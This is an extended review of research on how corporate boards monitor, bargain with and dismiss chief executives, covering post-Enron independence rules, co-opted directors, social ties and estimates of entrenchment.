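Weak boards did little visible damage in the 1950s and 1960s. There were crooks, such as the financier Lowell Birrell, who looted a dozen companies of millions of dollars and fled to Cuba. But in 1959 the dean of Yale Law School summed up informed opinion as "the system may be illogical, but it works". Cheffins (2015), in *Corporate Governance since the Managerial Capitalism Era*, attributes the limited damage largely to restraints other than boards. Tightly regulated banks avoided risky lending, unions could threaten long strikes, and regulators set prices in several large industries. Companies with little competition also tended to promote cautious bureaucrats.

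As those restraints weakened, more active boards and shareholders partly replaced them. Cheffins thinks the new checks were too weak to prevent the "imperial" chief executive of the late twentieth century or the accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom in the early 2000s. He thinks the checks became stronger after those scandals and the financial crisis of 2008.

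Congress responded to the scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires every listed company to have an audit committee made up entirely of independent directors. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq adopted rules that require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, who must meet regularly without the executives. The New York exchange also requires independent committees to nominate directors and set executive pay. Nasdaq's original rules didn't require those two committees, but any that a company set up had to be independent. Certain controlled companies, in which one person, group or company holds more than half of the votes, are exempt from the majority requirement.

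These rules wrote into law much of what Eisenberg had wanted from a monitoring board. In *Embattled CEOs* (2010), the law professors Kahan and Rock argue that chief executives have been losing power since about 2000, partly to their boards and perhaps even more to their shareholders. They compare the chief executive to Gulliver, tied down by many threads, each of which he could have snapped on its own.

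Their definition of power usefully covers more than winning votes. A chief executive is powerful if he can decide an important matter alone, keep it off the board's agenda or be sure of the board's approval. He is less powerful if others can punish him afterward for a decision they dislike. His power also depends on which decisions he can make and how unreasonable they can be before people stop going along. For example, he may be free to sell a division at any sensible price, but not at a ridiculous one.

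Most of the change in who sits on boards came before the rules. Kahan and Rock cite estimates by the law professor Jeffrey Gordon that insiders fell from half of directors in 1950 to about a tenth in 2005, while independent directors rose from about 20% to about 80%. At S&P 500 companies, 69% of directors were already independent in 2000. The clearest later change was among outsiders with family or business ties to the company, who fell from 14.5% of directors in 2000 to 6.4% in 2007 in a sample that included smaller companies.

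Boards also changed how they worked. In Korn/Ferry's surveys, the typical audit committee met three times a year in 1997 and nine times in 2007. The share of boards with a formal process for evaluating the chief executive rose from under 70% to about 92%. Among companies whose chief executive also chaired the board, the share with a lead outside director rose from around 30% in 2002 to 84% in 2007. Some outside directors began meeting large shareholders or employees, or hiring consultants to review the executives' plans. Kahan and Rock also point to a rise in dismissals of chief executives.

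Direct contact with employees and outside consultants is probably the most important of these changes, because it weakens the executive's control of information. The committee figures are weaker evidence, since a committee can meet nine times a year and approve everything. Chief executives also kept some of their old sources of influence. Kahan and Rock's own table shows that in 2007, at 72% of S&P 500 companies, fewer than half of the outside directors had served longer than the chief executive. Kahan and Rock call their analysis somewhat conjectural and write, "Maybe we are completely wrong that CEO power has declined."

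Dammann (2010), in *How Embattled Are U.S. CEOs?*, cautioned that power is hard to measure, questioned how much the new rules had done and was not convinced that there was a long-term trend. With only a few years of data around a wave of scandals, it is hard to tell a lasting change from a temporary reaction. *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023) argues that chief executives with a reputation for exceptional vision or leadership still have significant power over their boards, even though shareholders have become more powerful. The average chief executive may therefore have lost power even if the most celebrated ones have not.

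### Jensen's verdict on the boards of the 1980s

Michael Jensen, one of the founders of agency theory, had already concluded that most boards were bad at checking chief executives. In *The Modern Industrial Revolution, Exit, and the Failure of Internal Control Systems* (1993), he argued that boards rarely acted without a crisis. The takeovers that had disciplined managers in the 1980s had nearly stopped, which left that job to boards. Buyouts of the kind he favored fell from $80 billion in 1988 to slightly over $1 billion in 1991.

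Jensen's main example was General Motors, whose board dismissed the chief executive, Robert Stempel, in 1992. Although the press called this a revolt, Jensen called it a failure, because the company had put off major changes for over a decade and had lost $6.5 billion in the two years before the board acted. His second example was IBM.

To measure the damage, Jensen studied 432 large companies from 1980 to 1990. He asked what each would have been worth if it had put its research money, and its capital spending beyond depreciation, into an investment of similar risk that paid 10% a year. General Motors spent $67.2 billion on research and this additional capital spending, and its shares were worth $26.2 billion at the end of the period. On the measure Jensen thought best, it was worth about $100 billion less than it would have been under the alternative. Jensen noted that all the shares of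 Toyota and Honda together were worth $21.5 billion in 1985.

Jensen's result for General Motors is hard to dismiss, because it was a loss of at least $90 billion on all three of his measures. The method is less reliable for other companies. AT&T's result ranged from a loss of $34.5 billion to a gain of $21.3 billion, depending on what Jensen assumed would have happened without the spending. The results also depended on share prices at the end of 1990, and he noted that the Japanese companies near the top of his list would have done less well a little later.

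On his preferred measure, the average company beat the alternative by about $1.1 billion and the median company by $200 million. Jensen replied that these figures overstated companies' performance, because the sample left out failed companies and the 1980s were unusually good for shares. He also thought that effective boards would have prevented many of the worst losses. They would surely have prevented some, but risky research can produce large losses even when everybody does their job, so it is impossible to tell from the list of losers how many of the losses were the board's fault.

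Jensen gave the familiar explanation that chief executives controlled the agenda and the information, and that boards valued courtesy over frankness. John Hanley, the retired head of the chemical company Monsanto, agreed to join a board on condition that he could meet its lawyer and outside accountants. At the first dinner, the chief executive joked that Hanley seemed unsure whether he was a director or the chief executive, and Hanley quit after a year.

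Jensen blamed "bad systems or rules, not bad people", so unlike the pessimists among hegemony theorists, he expected better rules to help. He wanted boards of no more than seven or eight people, with the chief executive as the only insider and someone else as chair. He also wanted new directors to invest at least $100,000 of their own money in the company's shares, and large investors to take part in strategy.

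Companies later adopted some of these proposals. By 2007, according to Kahan and Rock, the average S&P 500 board still had between ten and eleven members, but only one or two of them were employees. In 2006, just 26% of the hundred largest companies separated the jobs of chairman and chief executive. Most of the rest appointed a lead director, the milder reform that Lipton and Lorsch had proposed. The private meetings of independent directors address Jensen's complaint about the agenda better than his complaint about information, because directors who meet alone may still know only what the executives have told them.

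Jensen's most lasting point may be that a board rightly does little when a company is well run, but then develops habits that suit good times and make it slow to react when things go wrong. He treated this as a weakness in the design of boards. Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach later showed that a board could end up in much the same position by making sensible decisions.

### Boards that bargain

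In *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, Hermalin and Weisbach (1998) asked how directors whom the chief executive helps choose can still supervise him effectively. They answered with a model in which the executive has to earn his influence over the board.

The model runs as follows.

1. A company has a chief executive whose ability nobody knows for certain, including him.
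2. The first results come in. They reflect both ability and luck, so the directors revise their opinion of him but are still unsure.
3. If the directors keep him, they bargain with him over his pay and over who will fill vacancies on the board. He wants to keep his job and therefore prefers directors who will not look too closely.
4. The new board decides how hard to look for more information about him. Less independent directors find this more unpleasant and do less of it.
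5. If the board finds out that he is worse than a likely successor, it replaces him.

The executive's bargaining power in the third step comes from how able he seems compared with his possible replacements. The negotiation can be entirely unspoken. A chief executive and his directors have in effect struck a bargain when he suggests an old colleague for the board and they see no reason to refuse a man with his record.

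This example uses invented numbers and a simpler setup than Hermalin and Weisbach's. Possible chief executives' ability is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so a replacement has an expected ability of 0. The first result equals the executive's ability plus luck, which also has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Since ability and luck vary equally, the board should credit half of any result to ability. After a result of 2, its best estimate of the executive's ability is 1. Whatever the result, the remaining uncertainty about ability has a variance of 1/2, or a standard deviation of about 0.71.

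Now suppose the board can look once more and learn the executive's ability exactly. It will keep him if his ability is above 0 and replace him if it is below. The extra look helps only when it changes the board's decision.

After a result of 0, there is a 50% chance that the executive is worse than a replacement, and if he is, the shortfall averages 0.56. The look is worth half of that, or about 0.28. After a result of 2, there is only an 8% chance that he is worse than a replacement, and the average shortfall in that case is 0.32. The look is now worth about 0.025, less than a tenth as much. In general, if *m* is the size of the gap between the executive's estimated ability and a replacement's, and *σ* is the remaining standard deviation, the value of a look is

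*σ* × φ(*m*/*σ*) − *m* × Φ(−*m*/*σ*),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left.

| First result | Estimated ability | Chance that a look changes the decision | Value of a look |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | 8% | 0.025 |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 24% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1 | 8% | 0.025 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2% | 0.004 |

After a result of −2, the board would dismiss the executive without investigating, so investigating helps only if it changes the directors' minds, which is unlikely. Investigating is most valuable when the directors are unsure whether to keep him.

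Oversight weakens after success for two reasons. First, if a look loses the company 0.05 through time, fees and bad feeling, a board that cares only about the shareholders will take it after a result of 0 or 1 but not after a result of 2. Second, success gives the executive bargaining power. After a result of 2, the company expects to lose 1 if he leaves but only 0.025 if it gives up the look, so it does better to keep him by agreeing to a friendlier board. After a result of 0, the company expects to lose nothing if he leaves, so the directors can refuse.

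Time has a similar effect even without great success. After nine results that average 0, the board knows an executive well enough that a look is worth only about 0.13. The model therefore implies that boards should watch new chief executives most closely and relax as they get to know them.

A friendly board can do harm when the company's circumstances change. The illustration assumes that the executive's ability stays the same, but the ability to run a company depends on what the company has to do. Suppose the market changes after a result of 2, so that the board's best estimate of the executive is still 1 but the variance goes back up to 1. A look is then worth about 0.083, more than three times what it was. The directors should start looking again, but they have already agreed to colleagues who would rather not. This resembles what happened at General Motors and IBM, which kept old strategies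 after their markets had changed.

The executive can also gain bargaining power without getting any better at the job. Only the gap between him and his likely successor matters, so driving out capable deputies works as well as good results. In the illustration, if the expected ability of a replacement falls to −1, an executive with an average result of 0 is in the same position as one with a result of 2 who faces ordinary competition. Directors also act on the ability they perceive, so a celebrated founder whom everybody thinks irreplaceable could get very light oversight even if they are wrong. This fits the account of superstar executives better than the idea that all chief executives dominate their boards.

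Hegemony theorists reasonably reply that the directors who bargain with the chief executive may already owe him their seats, in which case he influences both sides of the negotiation. The model applies best to a new chief executive who faces directors he did not choose, and is less reliable for one who has been in office for fifteen years.

### Why a trusting board might hear more

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) starts from the conflict between directors' two roles, advising the chief executive and supervising him. An executive who tells the board more gets better advice, but also helps it supervise him more closely. A more independent board supervises more strictly, so he may tell it less. Shareholders can then be better off with a board that is friendly to management.

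Suppose, again with invented numbers, that good advice on a troubled project is worth 2 to the chief executive and his job is worth 20. He will tell the board about the trouble only if the chance of being dismissed for it is below 10%. If a strict board would dismiss him 15% of the time, he keeps quiet, and the board can neither advise him nor dismiss him over the project. If a friendlier board would dismiss him only 5% of the time, he tells it about the trouble, and it helps with the project and occasionally removes him. In this case the friendlier board is better at supervision as well as advice.

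The example assumes that the board can learn of the trouble only from the executive. If the auditors or the project's engineers can tell the board directly, the strict board still finds out, and its strictness becomes useful again. The example also requires the friendly board to be willing to act in that 5% of cases. If the board would never dismiss him, the executive can be completely candid, but shareholders benefit only from the board's advice. Adams and Ferreira's argument therefore supports giving strict boards their own sources of information at least as much as it supports making boards friendly.

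Stewardship theorists go further and question whether executives need so much supervision. They think many executives identify with their company and care about achievement, responsibility and doing the job well. Such people work best when they have authority and are trusted, and a suspicious board may discourage them or make them guarded. Most of the directors whom Boivie and colleagues interviewed seem to hold a similar view.

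The sharpest practical dispute is over who should chair the board. Jensen thought a chief executive could not be trusted to run the meetings where the board judges him. The management scholars Lex Donaldson and James Davis, who developed stewardship theory, thought that serving as both chair and chief executive gave an executive the clear authority he needed. In a 1991 study of shareholder returns, they found no support for separating the two jobs and some support for combining them. But if boards reward successful executives with more power, as they do in Hermalin and Weisbach's model, better companies will tend to combine the jobs even if combining them does not improve their performance.

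Stewardship theory is probably true of many executives, but boards would find it hard to follow as advice because directors cannot easily tell a steward from somebody who behaves like one while things are going well. Trusting the wrong executive also does much more harm than irritating a trustworthy one, at least where the executive can do lasting damage before anybody notices.

### Where the predictions differ

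All these writers can explain why a successful company would have a friendly board, so finding one is little help in choosing between their accounts. Their predictions differ more about what happens when results, directors or rules change.

| What changes | If boards monitor | If boards bargain | If chief executives dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results are very good | Oversight continues much as before | Oversight weakens and new directors are friendlier | Oversight was already weak |
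| Results turn bad | The board acts early | The executive loses influence, and new directors are more independent | The executive keeps control until there is a crisis |
| The executive's own choices fill the board | Directors still protect their reputations by being strict | Directors are more lenient, mainly where he had first proved himself | Directors are more lenient whatever his record |
| Rules require more independent directors | Oversight improves | Boards partly offset the rules, and executives may tell them less | Little changes, because he finds agreeable people who qualify |

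Comparing companies that have independent boards with companies that have friendly ones gives only weak evidence of how boards affect performance. If successful executives obtain friendly boards and struggling companies bring in independent directors, friendly boards will be associated with good results even if they do some harm. Changes that companies did not choose, such as the stock exchange rules of 2003, allow better tests. In a later survey, Hermalin and Weisbach also complained that little of the empirical work on boards had started from formal theory.

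The most useful companies to study are those whose chief executive did very well, acquired a friendly board and then began to do badly. His influence should shrink along with his reputation if he earned it by bargaining, but he should keep it if he controls the board. Even then, a slow response could mean that the directors were unwilling to act, or that they had stopped looking and did not know about the trouble. Distinguishing the two requires finding out when they learned of it and how long they waited after that.

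## Who chooses directors, and whether independent directors act independently

The competing accounts of boards disagree about how lenient directors are toward a chief executive who helped recruit them. The first step in testing these accounts is to find out how people get onto boards.

### How a candidate reaches the board

Shareholders elect the directors but rarely have a choice of candidates, because the board normally nominates only one for each seat. Under the traditional plurality rule, an unopposed candidate can win with a single vote. Many large companies now expect a director who fails to win a majority to offer to resign, but the board can decline the offer. Shareholders almost always elect the company's slate (Cai, Garner and Walkling 2009, cited in Coles, Daniel and Naveen 2014, *Co-opted Boards*). The chief executive has much less influence when dissident shareholders run their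 own candidates, but such contests are rare.

Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, treated the chief executive as involved in choosing directors if he sat on the nominating committee or if the company had none. Companies where the chief executive was involved appointed fewer independent directors and more "gray" ones, meaning outsiders with conflicts of interest. Even when the new director was independent, the share price responded less favorably if the chief executive had been involved. The price response shows what investors expected of these directors, which may differ from how the directors later behaved.

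The stock exchange rules of 2003 largely ended this kind of involvement. By Shivdasani and Yermack's definition, the chief executive was involved at about 54% of large and medium-sized companies in 1998 and at 1.9% in 2010, according to Coles and colleagues. But an independent committee can still ask the chief executive for names. In 2011, Hewlett-Packard let its new chief executive, Léo Apotheker, join a special committee to find directors. The committee chose four people with professional ties to him, and investors were furious.

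American companies must disclose who recommended each new independent director. In *Searching for Directors*, Ferri, Ou and Wang (2025) checked the filings for 20,746 independent directors who joined boards between 2010 and 2019, and found that companies had disclosed the source for only 27%. Among the directors whose source was disclosed, search firms had recommended 42%, sitting independent directors 29%, and the chief executive or other executives 20%.

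The chief executive therefore no longer proposes most new directors, at least according to what companies disclose. Ferri and colleagues think he proposes more than the disclosures show, because companies like to publicize their use of a search firm and have reason not to mention his role. Search firms are also a weaker safeguard than they sound. About 26% of their successful candidates had a direct connection to somebody on the board, and in 70% of those cases it was to the chief executive. So roughly 18% of their successful candidates had a direct tie to him, only slightly below the figure of about 21% for candidates recommended by independent directors.

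Chief executives' candidates were more common at companies where the chief executive also chaired the board. They had no more executive experience than the independent directors' candidates and had spent less time on boards. Shareholders later cast more votes against them, which Ferri and colleagues take as a sign that these directors sided with management. The comparison covers only people who became directors, so it can't show whether better candidates were passed over.

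### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

Coles and colleagues did not need to know who had recommended a director. They assumed that co-opted directors probably owed the chief executive something. Their main measure is

co-option = directors who joined after the chief executive took office ÷ all directors.

A second measure, non-co-opted independence, is the fraction of the board made up of independent directors who were there before he took office.

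They applied both measures to S&P 1500 companies from 1996 to 2010, covering nearly 19,000 company-years. On the average board, 69% of directors were independent and 47% were co-opted. Only about 34% were independent and had joined the board before the chief executive took office.

A hypothetical nine-member board shows how the measures can differ. Its chief executive took office in 2019, after two years as an ordinary director.

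| | Joined before she took office | Joined afterward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Not independent | 2 (herself and a retired executive) | 1 (the finance chief) | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 5 | 9 |

Six of the nine directors are independent, or 67%. Five joined after the chief executive took office, so co-option is 56%. Two of the independent directors were on the board before her, so non-co-opted independence is 22%. If the board also had six independent directors on the day she took office, independence and non-co-opted independence were both 67% then, and co-option was zero. A count of independent directors alone would show no change, even though the directors who joined under her now have a majority and the two independent directors who were there before her would need three more votes to dismiss her.

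Real boards change in much the same way. Coles and colleagues found that the share of independent directors stays near 69% throughout a chief executive's time in office, while the share appointed after the chief executive took office rises as earlier directors leave.

Their most important result concerns dismissal. Chief executives are more likely to lose their jobs after the company's shares have done badly, and Coles and colleagues asked whether co-option weakens this link. Write *C* for co-option and *R* for the company's share return over the past year minus the market's. In their basic estimate, *R* changes the logarithm of the odds of a forced departure by

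(−2.15 + 2.02 × *C*) × *R*.

Suppose the shares trail the market by 30 percentage points, so *R* is −0.3. With no co-opted directors, the odds of a forced departure are about 91% higher than if the shares had matched the market. On the invented board, with *C* at 0.56, the odds are about 36% higher. If every director is co-opted, they are only 4% higher.

Chief executives' pay also rose with co-option, by about 22% between a board with no co-opted directors and a fully co-opted one. A more typical increase in co-option, equivalent to about three seats out of nine, was associated with 7% more pay, or roughly $345,000 a year. The extra pay did not seem to be compensation for risk, because the chief executive's wealth depended no more on the share price, and possibly less. Capital spending was about 10% higher at companies with fully co-opted boards than at those with no co-opted directors.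 That difference disappeared when Coles and colleagues compared companies within an industry instead of following each company over time, and they could not tell whether the extra investment hurt shareholders.

Non-co-opted independence, which counts only the independent directors who joined the board before the chief executive took office, predicted lower pay and a stronger response to bad returns. The usual count of independent directors predicted neither, probably because it also includes those who joined later. The earlier directors helped choose the chief executive, or at least saw somebody else do the job, and do not owe him their seats. Co-opted directors, who joined under him, have known the company only with him in charge and may feel grateful for the invitation. The evidence suggests that the earlier directors are stricter with him, even though firing somebody they had hired means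 admitting a mistake. Co-opted independent directors seemed to be no stricter than insiders.

The dismissal result has a weakness, however. Companies often describe a dismissal as a resignation, so Coles and colleagues counted any departure before the age of 60 as forced, even that of a 55-year-old who leaves for a better job. Their estimates also show more of these departures overall as co-option rises, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that friendly boards simply protect chief executives. If many of the extra departures were voluntary, they would have little to do with returns, and co-opted boards would look less responsive to returns than they are.

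### What later studies of co-option add

Researchers have since linked co-option to many other outcomes. In *Fiduciary duty or loyalty?* (2021), Zaman, Atawnah and colleagues studied penalties for corporate misconduct from 2001 to 2015. A one-standard-deviation rise in co-option was associated with 4.3% more misconduct, or about $323,000 more in fines. Co-opted directors also attended fewer meetings and proposed fewer agenda items, which suggests that inattention is part of the problem.

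Zaman and colleagues also looked at companies whose chief executive had died suddenly. After such a death, the same directors are no longer co-opted, because they all joined the board before the new chief executive took over. The link between co-option and misconduct held up, although the death also changed who ran the company. The link was strongest where the chief executive had little power, which is odd if powerful executives capture their boards.

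*Co-opted Boards and the Obfuscation of Financial Reports* (Tunyi, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,620 annual reports from 1,076 American companies and found that companies with more co-opted boards published reports that were harder to read. Reports were only 0.023 standard deviations harder to read for each one-standard-deviation increase in co-option, a difference no reader would notice. *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (Miah and Hasan, 2025) reports that co-opted boards adopt more defenses against takeovers. That would be more serious, because it would weaken the threat of takeover, an outside check on managers, as well as the board's own oversight.

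Co-option may also have benefits. *The bright side of co-opted boards* links co-opted independent directors to more innovation, and suggests that they protect executives from losing their jobs when a risky project fails. Coles and colleagues found preliminary evidence linking co-option to higher market value at companies that depend heavily on knowledge specific to the business. A weak link between bad returns and dismissal can therefore reflect a board's patience rather than its loyalty to the chief executive, and the statistic alone can't show which.

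### Friends and people alike

Directors who joined a board before its chief executive took office can still be close to him. The usual test of independence considers only financial and family ties. In *It pays to have friends* (2009), Hwang and Kim also considered social ties, and found that 87% of boards were independent by the usual test but only 62% were also socially independent. Those socially independent boards paid their chief executives less and tied pay and dismissal more closely to performance.

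Fracassi and Tate (2012), in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, tested whether such ties cause harm. They recorded whether directors and chief executives had worked together elsewhere, attended the same school at the same time or belonged to the same clubs and charities. Powerful chief executives were more likely to get new directors who had ties to them. To avoid comparing companies that had chosen different boards, Fracassi and Tate looked at directors who died or retired. A company's value rose when it lost a director with ties to the chief executive, and it rose significantly more than when it lost a director without such ties.

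That looks like the opposite of what Fogel and Ma found when well-connected independent directors died. The two results are consistent if it matters whom a director knows, since only a connection to the chief executive makes objecting awkward.

Directors' ties to the chief executive can cost shareholders money when companies make acquisitions. Companies with many such ties made more bids, and their average bid destroyed $473 million of their shareholders' wealth, $354 million more than the average bid by other companies. These losses were concentrated in companies whose shareholders had weak rights. But Lee (2012), in *Social Networks, Risk Taking, and Firm Value*, found that such ties made companies less likely to buy others.

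In a 2011 summary of their research, Fracassi and Tate offer two explanations for the harm. Directors may knowingly approve bad plans to protect a friendship or a future job, or people with similar lives may miss the same problems. Stricter duties might deter a disloyal director, but they would not stop one who sincerely thinks a bad plan is good.

According to Fracassi and Tate, a 1995 study by the management scholars James Westphal and Edward Zajac compared chief executives and directors by age, education and professional background, and found that chief executives who were more like their directors tended to be paid more. Westphal and Zajac's 1996 study found that chief executives with more control over appointments tended to bring in directors who had supported executive-friendly policies at other companies. Some directors evidently got more seats because they had a reputation for being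 agreeable, whereas Fama and Jensen thought directors would protect their reputations by monitoring.

Westphal also worked on *Set up for a Fall*, the study that linked flattery to overconfidence in chief executives. If similar people flatter each other more readily, a chief executive who picks directors like himself may lose good advice as well as supervision, even if nobody intends it.

### Success as a rival explanation

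Successful chief executives last longer, so more directors join under them. Co-option can therefore be a result of success. If one of nine directors is replaced each year, and bad chief executives last three years while good ones last ten, then any board where more than three directors joined under the current chief executive must have a good one. Such boards would rarely dismiss their chief executive, even if every director were strict.

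A single bad year should also count for less as a chief executive gains experience. In the earlier illustration of the bargaining model, where ability and luck varied equally, a result 2 worse than expected lowers the board's estimate of a new chief executive's ability by 1. After nine earlier results, the same disappointment lowers it by only about 0.18. A sensible board therefore reacts less to a veteran's bad year, and a veteran's board also has many co-opted directors.

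Coles and colleagues only partly solved this problem. When they removed the part of co-option that the chief executive's tenure predicted, the dismissal result became borderline. It lost statistical significance when they also allowed other features of governance to affect the board's response to returns, although a version of the co-option measure that gave longer-serving directors more weight held up better. Tenure alone also weakened the board's response to bad returns. The pay result is more secure, because tenure without co-option had no effect on pay.

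*CEO Power and Board Dynamics* (Graham, Kim and Leary, 2017) provides the longest run of evidence, with records of American companies from 1918 to 2011 covering more than 15,000 chief executives. Board independence rose when a new chief executive arrived and then fell over his time in office. It fell faster after strong results, and more slowly if the board was still unsure of his ability or an activist investor had targeted the company. This pattern is close to what Hermalin and Weisbach's model predicts, and is hard to explain if all chief executives dominate their boards from the start.

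But the same study, by Graham and colleagues, suggests that chief executives stay powerful after the reasons for their power have gone. It examined share prices when chief executives died or fell seriously ill. Over five days, shares returned about 3 percentage points more if the chief executive was powerful, meaning a founder, someone who had served for a long time or someone who also chaired the board. If these people were powerful only because they were more able, the shares should have returned less. It seems that many chief executives earn a friendly board on merit and then keep it for too long.

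Liu (2010), in *The Role of Networks in the CEO and Director Labor Market*, found that new chief executives reshape the board early in their tenure. Directors who were close to them in age and had worked for the same employers were more likely to stay, and connected newcomers replaced unconnected directors who left. This need not contradict Graham and colleagues, because a connected director can still count as independent.

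### When the rules forced companies to change

The rules that followed the Enron scandal provide a better test, because some companies already had a majority of independent directors and others had to add them. The comparison is still imperfect, because companies had been moving toward independent boards for years, so those still without one had in a sense chosen not to have one, as Kay and Vojtech (2015) point out in *Corporate governance responses to director rule changes*. Congress and the exchanges also changed several other things at about the same time.

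Companies that added independent directors to satisfy the rules did so under their existing chief executives, which increased co-option. Coles and colleagues used this forced increase to estimate the effects of co-option. They again found higher pay and a weaker link between returns and dismissal, though the dismissal result was borderline, and they found no clear effect on investment. The pay estimate was nearly four times as large as before. Taken literally, it implies that a fully co-opted board would more than double a chief executive's pay, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

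Wintoki and Xi (2019), in *Friendly directors and the cost of regulatory compliance*, found that companies weakened the effect of the rules by replacing insiders with outside directors who had social or other ties to management. In Fracassi and Tate's sample, about 15% of independent directors had ties to the chief executive, and this share stayed roughly constant while formal independence rose sharply. Graham and colleagues found that long-serving chief executives became more likely to also chair the board.

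None of this proves that the old boards were captured. *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017) mostly supports the view that companies had chosen boards that suited them. It also finds that some of the changes were cosmetic, because companies could partly comply by reclassifying directors. Companies might evade a good rule in much the same way as a bad one, so evasion alone does not show whether this rule was good.

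Company performance is more informative. *When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) compared companies by how hard it was for an outsider to learn about the business. Adding outside directors improved performance where learning was easy and worsened it where learning was hard.

A new director at a supermarket chain can compare its sales and margins with those of its rivals. At a company developing an unproven drug, the same person depends for information on scientists who report to the chief executive. Duchin and colleagues wrote in an earlier draft that poorly informed directors "may push the firm down unprofitable paths". If independent directors help the first kind of company about as much as they hurt the second, a study that averages the two will find no effect. This may be why so many earlier studies found none.

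This is the best evidence in the debate for treating independence and information as separate problems. It is not direct evidence about dismissal or pay, since outside directors can improve performance through advice as well as supervision. But it weakens both the strict version of managerial hegemony, which holds that independent directors are useless, and the simple opposing view that adding more of them reliably helps.

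Whether a chief executive's allies help the company also seems to depend on how easily outsiders can learn about it. Kim and Lu (2016), in *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?*, found that companies forced to make their boards more independent ended up with top executives who had closer ties to the chief executive. This did not happen where the chief executive gained social ties to independent directors instead, so he seems to have needed allies either on the board or among the executives. The closer ties among executives were associated with better performance only at companies that outsiders could not easily learn about.

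## How boards use their powers over dismissal and pay

A director's friendships and starting date matter only if they affect what the board does. A board's decisions about whether to keep the chief executive and how much to pay him are revealing because his interests can conflict plainly with the shareholders'. Both decisions also leave public records, although companies often have reasons to keep those records vague.

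### Outside directors and bad results

Weisbach, who later co-developed the bargaining model, wrote the classic study of dismissal, *Outside directors and CEO turnover* (1988). He found that poor results predicted a chief executive's departure more strongly when outsiders dominated the board than when insiders did.

This fits agency theory and counts against the strict version of managerial hegemony, in which the number of outsiders should make little difference. But the outsiders may not have caused the departures, since impatient shareholders might have demanded both new directors and a new chief executive.

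The result is also dated. Boards dominated by outsiders were distinctive in the 1980s, but by the time of Coles and colleagues' study, most directors were independent, and their number no longer predicted how a board would respond to bad returns. Some outsiders may lack the time to monitor a company closely. *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* (2004) found that boards with a majority of independent directors who each sat on three or more boards responded to bad results no more strongly than boards dominated by insiders.

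Open dismissals are uncommon, even after terrible results. *Performance-induced CEO turnover* (Jenter and Lewellen, 2020) summarizes older studies, which found that a company in the worst tenth of performers was only 2 to 6 percentage points more likely to dismiss its chief executive in a given year than one in the best tenth. Michael Jensen and Kevin Murphy concluded in 1990 that the threat of dismissal gave chief executives little incentive to do well.

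### What a low dismissal rate implies

Boards of the largest American companies dismissed about 2% of their chief executives a year between 1970 and 2006. The low rate could mean that boards protect bad executives, or that few executives are bad enough to be worth the trouble of replacing. Taylor (2010) built a model in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* to find out which explanation is right.

In the model, a board does not know how able its chief executive is. It learns from the company's profits and other signs, such as market share and how he spends his time. Each year it weighs the expected gain from a successor of unknown ability against the cost of making the change. Taylor then worked out how high that cost would have to be for boards in the model to dismiss chief executives as rarely as real boards did.

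Suppose a board expects its chief executive to stay another five years and to earn the company less each year than an average successor would. If a dismissal costs $300 million, the board should dismiss the chief executive once the expected shortfall passes $60 million a year. If it waits until the shortfall passes $260 million a year, it is behaving as if a dismissal cost $1.3 billion.

Taylor arrived at roughly those two costs, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where he teaches. About $300 million was a real cost to the company from severance, search fees and the disruption of a new team taking over. Directors, but not shareholders, felt the other $1 billion, which Taylor attributed to entrenchment. In his own summary, he gives a more cautious total of at least $200 million, but also attributes most of it to entrenchment.

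Boards act as if they would give up a billion dollars of shareholders' money, not their own, to avoid dismissing a chief executive. Taylor suggests that directors dislike the time and stress involved and the loss of a business ally or golfing friend, or that they care less about shareholder value than about working with somebody they find comfortable. His model can't separate these motives. Entrenchment is whatever remains after he subtracts the costs he could estimate, so it would also include any real cost he missed.

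Without entrenchment, boards in the model would dismiss 13% of chief executives a year, and the companies would be worth 3% more. Profitability would rise by only 0.5%, because bad chief executives would still do some damage before their boards recognized them, and most of the additional dismissals would be of people who were "bad but not horrible". Taylor adds that some entrenchment may help shareholders when they are hiring. Dismissed chief executives who go on to run another company usually get a much smaller one, so a talented candidate might refuse a job that offered no protection.

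The averages also combine very different companies. Taylor found almost no entrenchment in the larger half of the S&P 500, and less after 1990 than before. He thinks directors of very large companies may care more about their public reputations, which is what Fama and Jensen expected of directors in general. He estimates that the biggest companies dismiss about as many chief executives as their shareholders should want.

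Nickerson (2013), in *A Structural Estimation of the Cost of Suboptimal Matching in the CEO Labor Market*, used a similar method to estimate that switching chief executives costs the median company 20% of its annual earnings, and that this cost lowers the company's value by 4.8%. Most of the loss comes from companies keeping executives who would suit another company better, because of the cost of replacing them. A board can therefore keep the wrong chief executive for years even if it feels no loyalty to him.

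### Why estimates of dismissal differ

All these calculations depend on knowing which departures were dismissals. American companies must report a chief executive's departure and its date, but they generally do not have to say why it happened. *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025), a study by exechange, a firm that tracks such exits, found that 31% of announcements since 2017 gave no reason. Other announcements are hard to interpret. In August 2024 Starbucks announced that Laxman Narasimhan was "stepping down" with immediate effect after 17 months. The next day it told regulators both that his departure did not involve any disagreement with the company and that the company had terminated him without cause.

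Most researchers classify departures as forced or voluntary using some version of the rules that Robert Parrino published in 1997. A departure counts as forced if the press reports that the board forced the chief executive out. Otherwise, a departure at 60 or over counts as voluntary, and a departure before 60 counts as forced unless there is an innocent explanation, such as illness, a new job or long notice.

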